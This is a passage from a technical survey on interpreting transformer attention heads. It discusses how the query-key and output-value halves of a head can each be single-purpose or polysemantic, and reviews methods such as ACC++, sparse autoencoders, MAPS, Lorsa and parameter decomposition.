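Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the same directions in a method called ACC++, which explains why a head attended to one token in one prompt. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and the two tokens.
2. Split the stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier heads, MLP layers and the token's own embedding.
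3. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head's W_QK. Every combination of a source and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, and remove the largest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

The researchers repeat the procedure for the attended side. Most of the resulting signals use a single singular direction.

ACC++ ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so the ranking also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the attended token scores 6 and its only competitor scores 5, which gives the attended token 0.731 of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves this weight unchanged, while removing one that adds 2 to only the attended token's score cuts it to 0.269. Both signals look equally important in an attribution of the attended token's raw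 score.

To interpret the signals, the researchers collected the texts where each was strongest, had a language model write a short description, and had another model judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so passing is weak evidence that it identifies a reason for attending.

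The method separates two reasons why GPT-2 Small's head 9.9 attends to the recipient's name, which it copies in sentences about one person giving something to another. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same feature at "to", and this match leads head 9.9 to attend from "to" to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the head receives more general signals about parallel structure. The combined signals at "to" in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity.

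Head 9.9 thus finds the recipient in at least two ways. Whether they count as unrelated depends on the level of description, as it did for the "concordance heads". "Attend to the recipient" describes both, and the head copies a name either way, so this looks more like one task done using different signals than QK polysemanticity. An analysis based only on which heads take part would have missed the difference. It would also have missed differences between languages when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, which reused the same heads but often with language-specific signals.

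The method stops at MLP layers, so it can show that an MLP layer supplied a signal but not why. It also stops removing signals once the attention has fallen far enough, so it may miss a weaker reason for attending that would be the main one in another text.

### Learning the list of reasons

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn a head's reasons for attending from its attention patterns on a large amount of text. Their method, QK diagonalization, encodes queries and keys as two lists of features and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature at the same position. Each matched pair adds to the attention scores, and a softmax turns the total into a predicted pattern. Training rewards accurate patterns and few active features. If the method worked, each pair would be a candidate reason, and nobody would need to search through millions of combinations.

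With one dimension per pair, no tested setup matched the model's real attention patterns with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less while keeping the number of active features well below d_head. In almost every version, roughly 1,000 induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many features the dictionary had. When the method covered several heads at once, the remaining features tended to cancel one another out.

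Many of the induction features made sense, including ones that match surnames, syllables beginning with C or K, and words for directions. The researchers suspect that attention can't be rebuilt from a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs, though they couldn't rule out a problem with training. They moved on to pairs with several dimensions.

This result is compatible with the finding that one to four singular directions explain a head's attention in Pythia, because a head could use a few directions at a time and still need a great many over all its texts. The Pythia finding covers selected heads and token pairs on a single kind of sentence, whereas QK diagonalization has to reproduce everything the head does.

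An earlier project on three layers of GPT-2 Small suggests that the one-to-one matching was part of the difficulty. It also learned separate lists of query and key features, but let any query feature interact with any key feature, then trained a mask to remove the interactions that didn't matter. The reconstructed attention patterns recovered almost all of the model's performance. The mask removed more than 99.9% of possible pairs, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, though unused features inflate these counts.

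In two heads that attend to names, one key feature for names interacted strongly with two query features, one for prepositions and conjunctions and one for titles that come before a name. The researchers regarded these query features as distinct reasons to attend to a name. QK diagonalization would have to store the key feature twice to represent both interactions.

Several heads may also share one reason for attending. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, several heads share a pair of query and key components whose interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing this interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention was strong or moderate, not only in the clearest previous-token head. A search that treats each head separately would find this reason many times and might not recognise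 it as the same one.

### Testing a guess with controlled prompts

Once researchers suspect a reason for attending, they can test it with texts that vary it and little else. This can reveal limits that other methods miss. For the head that joins split years, attributions suggested a rule that would cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

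The same-set suppression head, which attends from a country to a foreign city, is a harder case. The tokens with the highest average attention in this head, on both the attending and the attended side, are mostly places, with some people and teams. But its attention on ordinary text follows no obvious rule. In one text, it attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is best known. This suggests that the head avoids things that belong together. In sentences written to test this, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

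Luger and colleagues then tested the head on 185 sentences, and it favoured the one foreign city among the five in 98% of them, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. To see how the weights produce this, they computed the head's query vector for each country in one fixed phrase and its key vector for each city in another, then subtracted the average from each set. The cosine between a country's query and the cities' keys averaged −0.47 for its own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere, so the head lowers the attention scores of a country's own cities without raising those of foreign ones.

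They then returned to an example that had puzzled them, in which the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". According to the attribution, the largest contribution came from a query feature for Ivory Coast paired with a key feature for Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity to the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10.

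These replacements fit the rule, but the other 51 African countries fit it less well. Their median attention was 0.27, well above Zambia's but less than a third of Ivory Coast's. Being a different country evidently lets the head attend to the "a" but doesn't determine how strongly. Other examples don't fit at all. Some don't involve places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they found part of what the head does with places. In the remaining examples, the head might attend for a broader version of the same reason or for an unrelated one, and testing more sentences about cities can't show which.

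### Competition among the attended tokens

Most of these methods can miss suppression, because it works through tokens that the head doesn't attend to. Suppose a country's name gives every city a score of 5, and the head subtracts 3 from the score of each of the country's own cities. A sentence contains four of the country's own cities, one foreign city, and ten other tokens that score zero. The foreign city gets 0.790 of the attention, but would get only 0.197 without the subtraction. Its own score is 5 in both cases, so attributing that score to feature pairs gives the same list and misses the suppression, which is why the foreign city gets more attention than the other cities.

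Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can calculate attributions for every attended token, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. Subtracting the average score of the other tokens helps only partly. In the example, the suppression quadruples the attention but raises this relative score only from 3.57 to 4.43. The average weights all the other tokens equally, whereas the softmax depends mostly on those with the highest scores.

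Friedman and colleagues looked for competition in GPT-2 Small by combining both halves of a head. For each output feature, they found the key feature that promotes it most and the query feature that attends to that key most strongly. They then searched for a distractor, a second key feature that attracts more attention from the same query but suppresses the output. For example, a head might promote "English" after "speaks" when a Canadian city appears earlier, unless the city is Montreal. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the output features had a distractor. The output feature tended to activate less on texts with the distractor, as expected.

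They also found a few cases where the result depends on how often each kind of token appears. Suppose a head gives both promoting and distracting tokens a score of 4, and writes +1 for promoters and −1 for distractors. With three promoters, two distractors and ten other tokens that score zero and write nothing, the output is +0.19. With two promoters and three distractors, it is −0.19. The sign changes because the counts differ, even though the score for each pair is the same in both texts. Friedman and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to find from the texts where a feature is most active, since those texts rarely contain the tokens that would have turned it off.

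ACC++ includes the competing tokens, but only for one prompt at a time. Sorted attention patterns show which tokens receive attention across millions of rows, but not the features responsible. None of these methods lists the priority rules a head follows across ordinary text, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another if it isn't. A head with such a rule could appear to have a single purpose in any sample where the preferred token is usually present.

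## Detecting separate kinds of written content

A plot can show where a head attends, but not why. What the head writes is harder to interpret, because it is a vector of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) therefore calls the output-value half of a head opaque and the query-key half legible, though this overstates how legible the query-key half is. Researchers need some way to label what a head writes before they can count its kinds of content.

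### Features in an attention layer's output

Kissane and colleagues did this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Each head averages its value vectors into a vector z of 64 numbers. The SAE's input is the z vectors of all twelve heads in the layer, joined end to end before W_O turns them into the layer's output. A separate SAE for each head would have made it obvious which head wrote a feature, but could have missed features that several heads write together.

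Each feature in the SAE's dictionary has a decoder vector, which is its direction in the joined z vectors. This vector splits into twelve slices, one for each head. The simplest way to credit a feature to a head is to compare the lengths of the slices:

credit of head k for feature i = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_m ‖d_im‖

Here d_ik is head k's slice of the decoder vector for feature i. For example, if a layer has three heads whose slices have lengths 3, 1 and 1, the heads get 60%, 20% and 20% of the credit.

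The other way is to look at a particular text and ask which head made the feature active. Apart from a constant and a cutoff at zero, the strength of a feature is a dot product between the joined z vectors and an encoder vector, which also splits by head:

strength of feature i = Σ_k w_ik · z_k

If the three heads contribute 0.5, 2 and 0 on some text, the second head accounts for 80% of the feature on that text, although its share based on decoder slices is only 20%. Each head's contribution can be split further by attended token, because z_k is a weighted sum of value vectors. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

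The slice lengths are quicker to compute, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double a head's W_V and halve its W_O, the model computes the same thing, but the head's z vector doubles in length. An SAE that learned the same features would then give that head longer slices and more credit. Multiplying each slice by the head's W_O before measuring its length would remove the problem.

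Replacing a layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features. They also checked one label without relying on the SAE. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". It relies on earlier heads that write information about the position of the repeated name, but previous work hadn't established what that information was. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it was whether the name had come before or after "and".

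To test this, the researchers took the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Using these outputs preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, measured against removing the outputs. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. So a feature's label can be a precise, testable description of what an attention layer writes.

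### The survey of GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used slice lengths to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They took the ten features with the highest credit for each head, read the texts where those features were active, and judged whether the ten were related.

| Verdict on a head's ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
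| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic includes every head outside the first row. If heads with one or two exceptions counted as single-purpose, the estimate would be 85%.

The annotator mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had studied, so comparing the survey with earlier work tested its accuracy. Its findings matched earlier work on several heads, including previous-token heads and heads that continue a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday". All ten features of head H6.9 (layer 6, head 9) were about induction. But the survey recovered only two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6, and it missed the known roles of some heads that help with the "John and Mary" sentences, though those may not be the heads' main roles.

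The top features of head H10.2 suggest that it has more than one role. Some copy digits, such as the second "8" in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". Others promote plausible characters in a web address, such as those that follow "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues wrote artificial prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets of prompts, removing H10.2 affected the model's loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

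This ablation is good evidence that the head does two jobs, but ablating a whole head can't show whether the query-key half or the output-value half is mixed.

The annotator judged H8.1 monosemantic, with the single job of moving prepositions. For each of its ten features, the head attended to a preposition, such as "with", "from" or "for", and promoted the same preposition. H5.10, the "context" head, also had ten features of one general type, each promoting words that suit the current context, but the annotator counted it as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated.

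The same template, applied to different material, could describe both H5.10 and H8.1. The verdicts differ because prepositions seem to belong together and the contexts didn't. That is a reasonable judgment about topics, but it doesn't show that H5.10's output-value matrix performs more kinds of operations than H8.1's.

### What the 90% figure measures

Although the features come from a head's output, they depend on both halves of the head. Writing out z shows why. Head k's contribution to a feature at position i is

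Σ_j A_ij (w_k · v_j)

where A_ij is the head's attention to position j, v_j is the value vector there, and w_k is the head's slice of the encoder vector. The feature is strong where the head attends to a token and the token has the right content. A label based on such texts therefore describes some mixture of the two.

The invented head attends either from a verb to its subject or from a quotation to its first word. In both cases, it writes the attended word's language. Its feature for French would be active on some verbs and on words in some quotations. Someone reading those texts might well report that the head has two jobs, even though W_OV writes only one kind of content.

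A real example is a pair of induction heads in layer 5, H5.1 and H5.5. The top output features of H5.1 were about "long" induction, in which at least the last two tokens match an earlier passage, while those of H5.5 mostly needed only one matching token. Kissane and colleagues measured attention and confirmed that the heads also differ in where they attend. On real text with a long match, H5.1 gave an average of 0.55 of its attention to the token that should come next. When they altered the earlier passage so that only one token matched, this fell to 0.05, while H5.5 still gave 0.43.

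Pure copying causes another problem because it can produce ten features with little in common. In a small two-layer model, the researchers found hundreds of induction features, each predicting one particular token. One is active when the current token came just before "board" earlier in the text. Someone who recognises the pattern will group such features together, as happened with H6.9. If the copied material is harder to recognise, the same kind of head may appear to do ten separate jobs.

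These two problems make the output-value half look more mixed than it is. The survey can also make a head look less mixed than it is, because ten features can't show that a head has only one role. If a second role accounted for 5% of a head's features, ten features drawn at random would miss it about 60% of the time. The survey instead used the features with the highest credit for the head, which made a weaker role even less likely to appear and put features shared by several heads at a disadvantage.

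The 90% figure is therefore an estimate of what share of heads in one small model have strong output features that a person would consider unrelated. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on output-value polysemanticity.

### Splitting the output into feature pairs

OV attribution comes closer to measuring the output-value half because it includes the feature that the head reads as well as the one it writes. It takes one attending position and one attended position at a time and ranks the value-output pairs from the earlier formula for a head's output. These pairs all have the same attention weight, so the weight doesn't affect their ranking. If "plural noun" to "plural subject" is the largest pair at a weight of 0.9, it is still the largest at 0.1.

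Examining value features can show that seemingly unrelated output features come from the same operation. Luger and colleagues applied OV attribution to the answer selection head on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In all three, the head copied content stored at the attended token. An SAE trained only on the head's output might have represented the answer label, the sentiment and the words of dialogue as three unrelated features.

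Attention still affects the result when researchers combine many texts, since it determines which tokens enter the sample. A head that attends only to names will seem to write only names, regardless of what its W_OV would write for a verb. For most purposes this is desirable, because content that a head never writes doesn't affect the model. But a list of observed pairs therefore describes the output-value matrix only on the tokens that the query-key half selects.

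The same selection complicates another test by Luger and colleagues. They collect the token pairs for which a head's output is largest, multiply each attended token's stream vector by W_OV and its attention weight, and plot the results along the few directions in which they vary most. This test produced the three clusters mentioned earlier for the head that links split years, split words and line breaks. The outputs of the answer selection head formed one continuous cloud.

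The three clusters are weaker evidence of output-value polysemanticity than they seem. This head attends to the token "1" for years, to the first pieces of long words, and to line breaks. These tokens are so different that a head that just copied whatever it attended to would also produce three clusters. Luger and colleagues are similarly cautious and treat the plots as a source of hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation aren't necessarily the ones that matter. OV attribution on examples from each cluster would show whether the head performs the same operation in all three.

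### Reading W_OV through the vocabulary

The weights can also be read without running the model on any text, which removes attention from the measurement altogether. Take the embedding e_s of a token s, multiply it by W_OV, and compare the result with the direction u_t that raises the probability of a token t:

M_st = u_tᵀ W_OV e_s

A high value means that the head promotes t when it attends to s. For example, if the highest value in the row for "France" is in the column for "Paris", the head promotes "Paris" most strongly when it attends to "France". Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of this matrix to detect copying.

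Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used this reading to survey heads with a method called MAPS. They collected token pairs for 20 relations in four categories: knowledge (country to capital), language (verb to past tense), translation (English to French) and algorithmic (word to first letter). For each head and relation, they counted how often the correct t was among the ten highest values in the row for s, with a stricter limit for copying and a looser one for models with large vocabularies. They considered a head to implement a relation if it passed this test for at least 15% of the pairs. Looking for the lowest values instead identifies heads that suppress the correct answer.

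One test of whether the weights predict what heads write compared each head's score with its output on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was above 0.7 for most relations when the head was forced to attend only to the final word. It usually stayed similar when the head could attend normally, but for "word to last letter" it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

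Elhelo and Geva take such drops as a sign that a head may switch operations depending on context. W_OV is the same matrix in both runs, but the head also attends to other tokens, whose content is added to that of the final word or replaces it. The drop therefore measures the influence of the query-key half.

They also removed heads to see whether the model used them. When they removed the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores from Pythia 12B, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on other relations hardly changed. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95%. The effects were often less specific to one relation. Removing the heads for "adjective to comparative" reduced accuracy on that relation from 91% to 20%, but also reduced it on other tasks from 92% to 63%, so some of these heads evidently write content that other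 tasks need too.

Many heads implemented more than one relation, and every head that earlier researchers had named for one function also had others. This evidence of mixing in the output-value half is more direct than the GPT-2 Small survey's, because the scores don't depend on where a head attends, and it comes from newer and larger models. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models, and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models.

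These percentages aren't directly comparable with 90%. Naming capitals and naming a company's products are both "knowledge", so a head that does both wouldn't count as mixed. The list of relations is also fixed at 20, and a head may have functions that aren't on it. On the other hand, the 15% threshold is low enough that a head can count as performing a relation while getting most of its pairs wrong.

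The fixed list also affects the trend with model size. GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120, so the larger model has more room to give each of the 20 relations its own head. Its heads could therefore appear less mixed even if they do just as many jobs in total. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes the opposite trend, with larger models packing more functions into each head. The MAPS percentages are evidence against that view for the relations tested, but they don't show whether it holds for everything that heads write.

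Elhelo and Geva also used each head's weights to look for roles outside the fixed list. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV lengthens most relative to their original size, listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judgments about whether a pattern was present matched GPT-4o's. But a pattern among the 30 most affected tokens, like a pattern among ten SAE features, doesn't rule out other roles for the head.

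Vocabulary readings work best in the middle and later layers. In early layers, heads often write information for later layers to use, such as "the previous token was X", which doesn't correspond to promoting any word. The readings miss operations on phrases or positions for the same reason. They can also include content that a head never writes in practice, if its query-key half never attends to the tokens that would produce it.

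### Replacing a layer with one-dimensional heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the contents by training a new attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, to imitate the original. Each new head reads one direction and writes one direction, so it can move only a single number from each attended token. The layer has thousands of these heads, and only the most strongly active ones contribute at each position.

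He et al. suspect that an attention layer's real units are mixed within heads and spread across them. As part of their evidence, they say the GPT-2 Small survey failed to interpret more than 90% of heads. But the survey found that most heads had unrelated features, many of which could be interpreted individually.

For Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. For Llama-3.1 8B, it replaces the 32 heads in a layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time. The replacement layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals.

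In Lorsa, He and colleagues kept full-size query-key circuits. They would have preferred one-dimensional ones, but the imitation got noticeably worse when they gave the new heads fewer query-key dimensions than the originals had. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from one-dimensional feature pairs. Lorsa saves parameters by sharing each query-key circuit among many small heads. In a Pythia layer, roughly 6,000 Lorsa heads share only 96 query-key circuits, with 64 heads on each.

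The small heads are often easy to describe. One reads an earlier "you" and promotes "you" when the current token matches the token before that earlier "you", as in "thank you". It corresponds about equally to two of the original model's induction heads. About a quarter of the learned heads are similarly spread over several original heads.

In Llama-3.1 8B, three small heads carry the first number in "36+62=". One indicates that it's between 27 and 43, another that its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third that its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, which together leave only 36.

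Lorsa heads and SAE features from Pythia-160M scored similarly on an automated test of how well a language model could describe each head or feature. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons, worse in three, and about the same in the rest.

Luger and colleagues' objection to splitting copying across many units applies to Lorsa, attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, which all write along one direction at a time. The Lorsa examples that He and colleagues list for Pythia-160M include induction for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian. Three heads in the same layer all have the description "abbreviations in parentheses". Counting these units would give eight kinds of content where two might be enough.

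Sharing a query-key circuit may not reliably show that small heads are parts of the same original head. Small heads on the same circuit often have related functions, but He and colleagues also found groups with no clear connection in meaning. Such a group looks like one original head that writes unrelated content, but it could equally result from the design, since 6,000 heads have to share 96 circuits whether or not their contents are related.

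A large part of each trained Lorsa layer is also inactive, and its imitation errors resemble those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same content. Despite these limitations, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with a similar replacement for MLP layers, so users can trace how Qwen3-1.7B computes an answer through both attention and MLP layers.

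### Holding attention fixed

An experiment can isolate the output-value half by keeping a head's attention weights from one text and using the value vectors from another. The reverse experiment keeps the values and changes the attention weights. The two texts must have the same number of tokens so that each weight has a value vector to multiply. The first experiment must replace the value vectors rather than the tokens, because a different token would also have a different key, which could change where the head attends.

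Suppose a head can attend to two tokens. In the first text, neither token contains the content of interest, and the head gives them 0.9 and 0.1 of its attention. In the second text, the second token contains that content at strength 3, and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Pairing the attention weights from either text with the token contents from either text gives four combinations.

| Attention weights | Values | Amount written |
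|---|---|---|
| First text | First text | 0 |
| First text | Second text | 0.3 |
| Second text | First text | 0 |
| Second text | Second text | 2.7 |

Changing the values alone adds 0.3, changing the attention alone adds nothing, and changing both adds 2.7. The separate effects don't add up to the combined effect because the output is a product of attention and values. A researcher who changed only one could easily conclude that the other was responsible for the whole effect.

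In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran both on selected heads of Pythia-410M. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As. They measured how the model's preference between two incorrect words, "various" and "successful", differed between prompts with 50 Bs and prompts with 150 Bs.

When all the Bs came first, one head accounted for nearly all of the effect. Replacing only what this head wrote from each token scored 0.88, where 1 means an exact match to the original effect and 0 means no improvement. Replacing only its attention pattern scored 0.35. This is head 2 in layer 10, but it is unrelated to GPT-2 Small's H10.2.

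The output-value half reproduced more of the effect in this case. The two scores add up to 1.23, and Li and colleagues warn that the two experiments don't divide the complete effect between them, so the scores can't be read as shares. The score also falls when a replacement overshoots the complete effect, so 0.88 could mean 88% or 112% of it. In two of the three other orderings of the symbols, the value replacement again did better for the heads they examined. In the remaining ordering, both replacements had substantial effects.

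Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, separated the two halves in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each image is a row of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the model answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They recorded the model's activations on one image and question (the source) and copied some of them into a run on another (the target). Attention heads called binding heads find the panel that matches the question, and others called relay heads carry that panel's location to the point where the model gives the answer.

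| What they copied from the source | Result in the target run | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 binding heads | Letter at the source's location | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads | Letter for the source's question | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | Letter at the location the source's layout implies | 83.1% |
| Those queries and keys together | Letter at the source's location | 95.0% |
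| Image values read by the binding heads | No change | 95.4% |
| Values read by 16 relay heads | Letter at the source's location | 87.5% |

Copying new values into the relay heads was enough to change the answer, even though their queries and keys stayed the same. It was not enough in the binding heads, because their contribution depends on where they attend, and copying values left their attention unchanged.

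Values may still matter for the binding heads. The image values they read contain the panel's location, and the panels are in the same places in both images, so copying those values replaced one set of locations with an identical set. A value experiment can only detect content that differs between the two texts or images. Attention also matters for the relay heads. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases.

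Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also hold attention weights fixed, but they calculate contributions without changing anything in the model. They trace these contributions backwards from the model's answer through each head, along separate query, key and value branches. On sentences like the "John and Mary" example, the value branch of the heads that suppress the repeated name led back to induction heads and heads that detect repetition. This agrees with earlier experiments that changed activations.

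The calculation can't show which half of a head matters more, because it gives each of the three branches an equal third of the credit. High credit can also be misleading, since components in GPT-2 Small's first layer received it whether or not the prompt contained the task.

None of these studies held attention fixed to count the kinds of content that one head writes. For H10.2, a researcher could freeze the head's attention on the prompts for copying digits and completing web addresses, then remove from the value vectors only the directions that carry digits and check whether the model still completed web addresses as well as before. The reverse test would remove the directions that matter for web addresses and measure digit copying.

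If removing either job left the other intact, the output-value half would have two separable kinds of content. The two kinds could still be related, since the same procedure might also separate "2" from "7" in a head that only copies digits. The researcher would still have to check whether one description, such as "copy the attended token", predicts both results.

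## Why one half can be single-purpose while the other is mixed

For each token it can attend to, an attention head reads the same residual stream vector twice. Its key weights, W_K, extract whatever affects the attention score, and its value weights, W_V, extract whatever the head will pass on. Because W_K and W_V are separate matrices, they can read different directions in that vector. The properties that attract the head's attention to a token therefore needn't be the ones the head passes on.

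At "sat" in "The cat sat", for instance, an induction head's key weights read prev(cat), while its value weights read "sat" itself.

The same separation lets one half of a head serve a single purpose while the other serves several. Suppose a token's residual stream holds three numbers, which mark whether the token is the subject of a verb, whether it is plural and whether it is a legal term. Head A's key weights read only the first number and its value weights read the other two, while head B's do the reverse.

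| Token | Stream | A's key | A's value | B's key | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| plaintiff | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

For any given query, Head A gives "dogs" and "plaintiff" the same attention score, but it writes a different output for each. Head B can attend to "dogs" from one kind of query and to "plaintiff" from another, but it writes the same output for both.

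If training did nothing to align a head's key and value weights, they would have little in common. Suppose each reads a random 128-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream. A direction that lies entirely in the key subspace then has, on average, a sixth of its squared length in the value subspace, or about 41% of its length. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, it has about 18% of its length there. Training can align the two where that helps, so these figures are only a baseline.

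Training also doesn't directly push the two halves to match, because the model's predictions depend only on the sum of the heads' outputs in each layer. If two heads have identical attention patterns, only the sum of their W_OV matrices affects the output, so training can divide the contents between them in any way, including one that gives each head a mixture of unrelated contents. If two heads have the same W_OV instead, only the sum of their attention patterns affects the output. For example, if one head gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 of its attention and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the output is the same as if both heads gave each token 0.5, although neither head would then favour one token.

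*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines this freedom in small transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The residual stream keeps the factors in perpendicular subspaces, but the heads needn't follow that division. Some specialise in one factor, some combine to handle one, and some contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and how training proceeds. A head's attention pattern can look meaningless even when the heads' combined output matches the calculation that theory predicts.

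A comparison of GPT-2's 144 heads also suggests that the halves vary independently. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compares several measures of each head's query-key matrix, such as how asymmetric it is, with a score for how much its output-value matrix copies. The query-key measures reflect where a head attends. Previous-token heads tend to have asymmetric matrices, and heads that look for a duplicate of the current token have symmetric ones. No correlation between these measures and the copying score passed the paper's strict threshold, though with 144 heads a correlation of up to about 0.27 could have fallen short. Copying is also only one property of the output-value half, so the halves might be linked in some other way.

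### One reason, many contents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides most of the evidence that a head can attend for a simple reason but move varied content. It studies a 67-million-parameter model with four layers of six heads each. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A matrix can have more components than rows. A second network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each component matters to the model's output at each token. Training rewards low values, so that as few components as possible count as important at any one token.

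To keep the method from marking everything as unimportant, training also includes a removal test. Removing a component with zero importance, fully or partially, should leave the model's predictions unchanged, whichever other unimportant components are removed with it. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an optimiser searches for the one that changes the predictions most, and training penalises that change. Removing all the unimportant components together wouldn't be enough, because two important components that cancel each other out could be wrongly marked as unimportant. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output.

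In layer 1, the second of four, the method found 15 query components, 48 key components, 226 value components and 97 output components in use. The layer therefore uses fewer components to decide where to attend than to decide what to write. But the counts cover all six heads together, and most components have some weight in every head, so they don't show how many reasons for attending or kinds of content any single head has. Six heads that each carry one kind of content could need as many value components as six heads that each carry a mixture.

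A value component is also not the same as a kind of content. One component matters on "and", "or" and "but", another on words about time and place, such as "December" and "South", and several on punctuation. A copying head would need many such components and still do one job. The softmax may also widen the gap between the two halves' component counts, because the decomposition can drop anything in the query-key half that raises every score equally.

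The number of components is more stable than the components themselves. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use across the whole model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But when they repeated the decomposition from a different random start, the components' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with their closest matches, compared with 0.13 before training. Layer 1 may also be unusual, since it uses 848 components in total and the other layers use between 1,943 and 3,709.

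This layer's attention to recent tokens, mentioned earlier, comes from the query component q:316, which matters on 96.7% of tokens, and the key component k:329, which matters on 99.8%. Since both are almost always active, their joint contribution to the score depends mainly on how far apart the two tokens are, so a token receives attention simply because it is recent.

Removing the pair's interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens. The researchers also removed individual query components, and only removing q:316 visibly reduced that attention.

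Another measurement is how often each key component matters on tokens where a given value component does. By this measure, the key component k:329 accompanies every kind of value component. This is to be expected of a component that is nearly always active, but it illustrates how the same reason for attending to a token can go with many kinds of content. Attending to a token because it is recent doesn't restrict what the token contains.

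What each head carries from a recent token depends on its own value weights. To compare heads, the researchers formed the matrix W_OVᵀ W_OV for each one, which records the directions the head reads and how strongly it reads them. They gave more weight to directions in which the stream varies a lot, then calculated a cosine similarity for each pair of matrices. Two heads that read the same directions equally strongly would score 1, and two that read perpendicular directions would score 0. Without the weighting, two random heads of this size would score about

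d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128 / 897 ≈ 0.14

For the weighted version, the researchers estimated the random level by simulation. The directions the heads read overlap about as much as random directions would, and the directions they write to overlap about as much or slightly more. Several heads therefore seem to attend for the same reason but carry largely different information. However, scores near the random level don't show that training pushed the heads apart.

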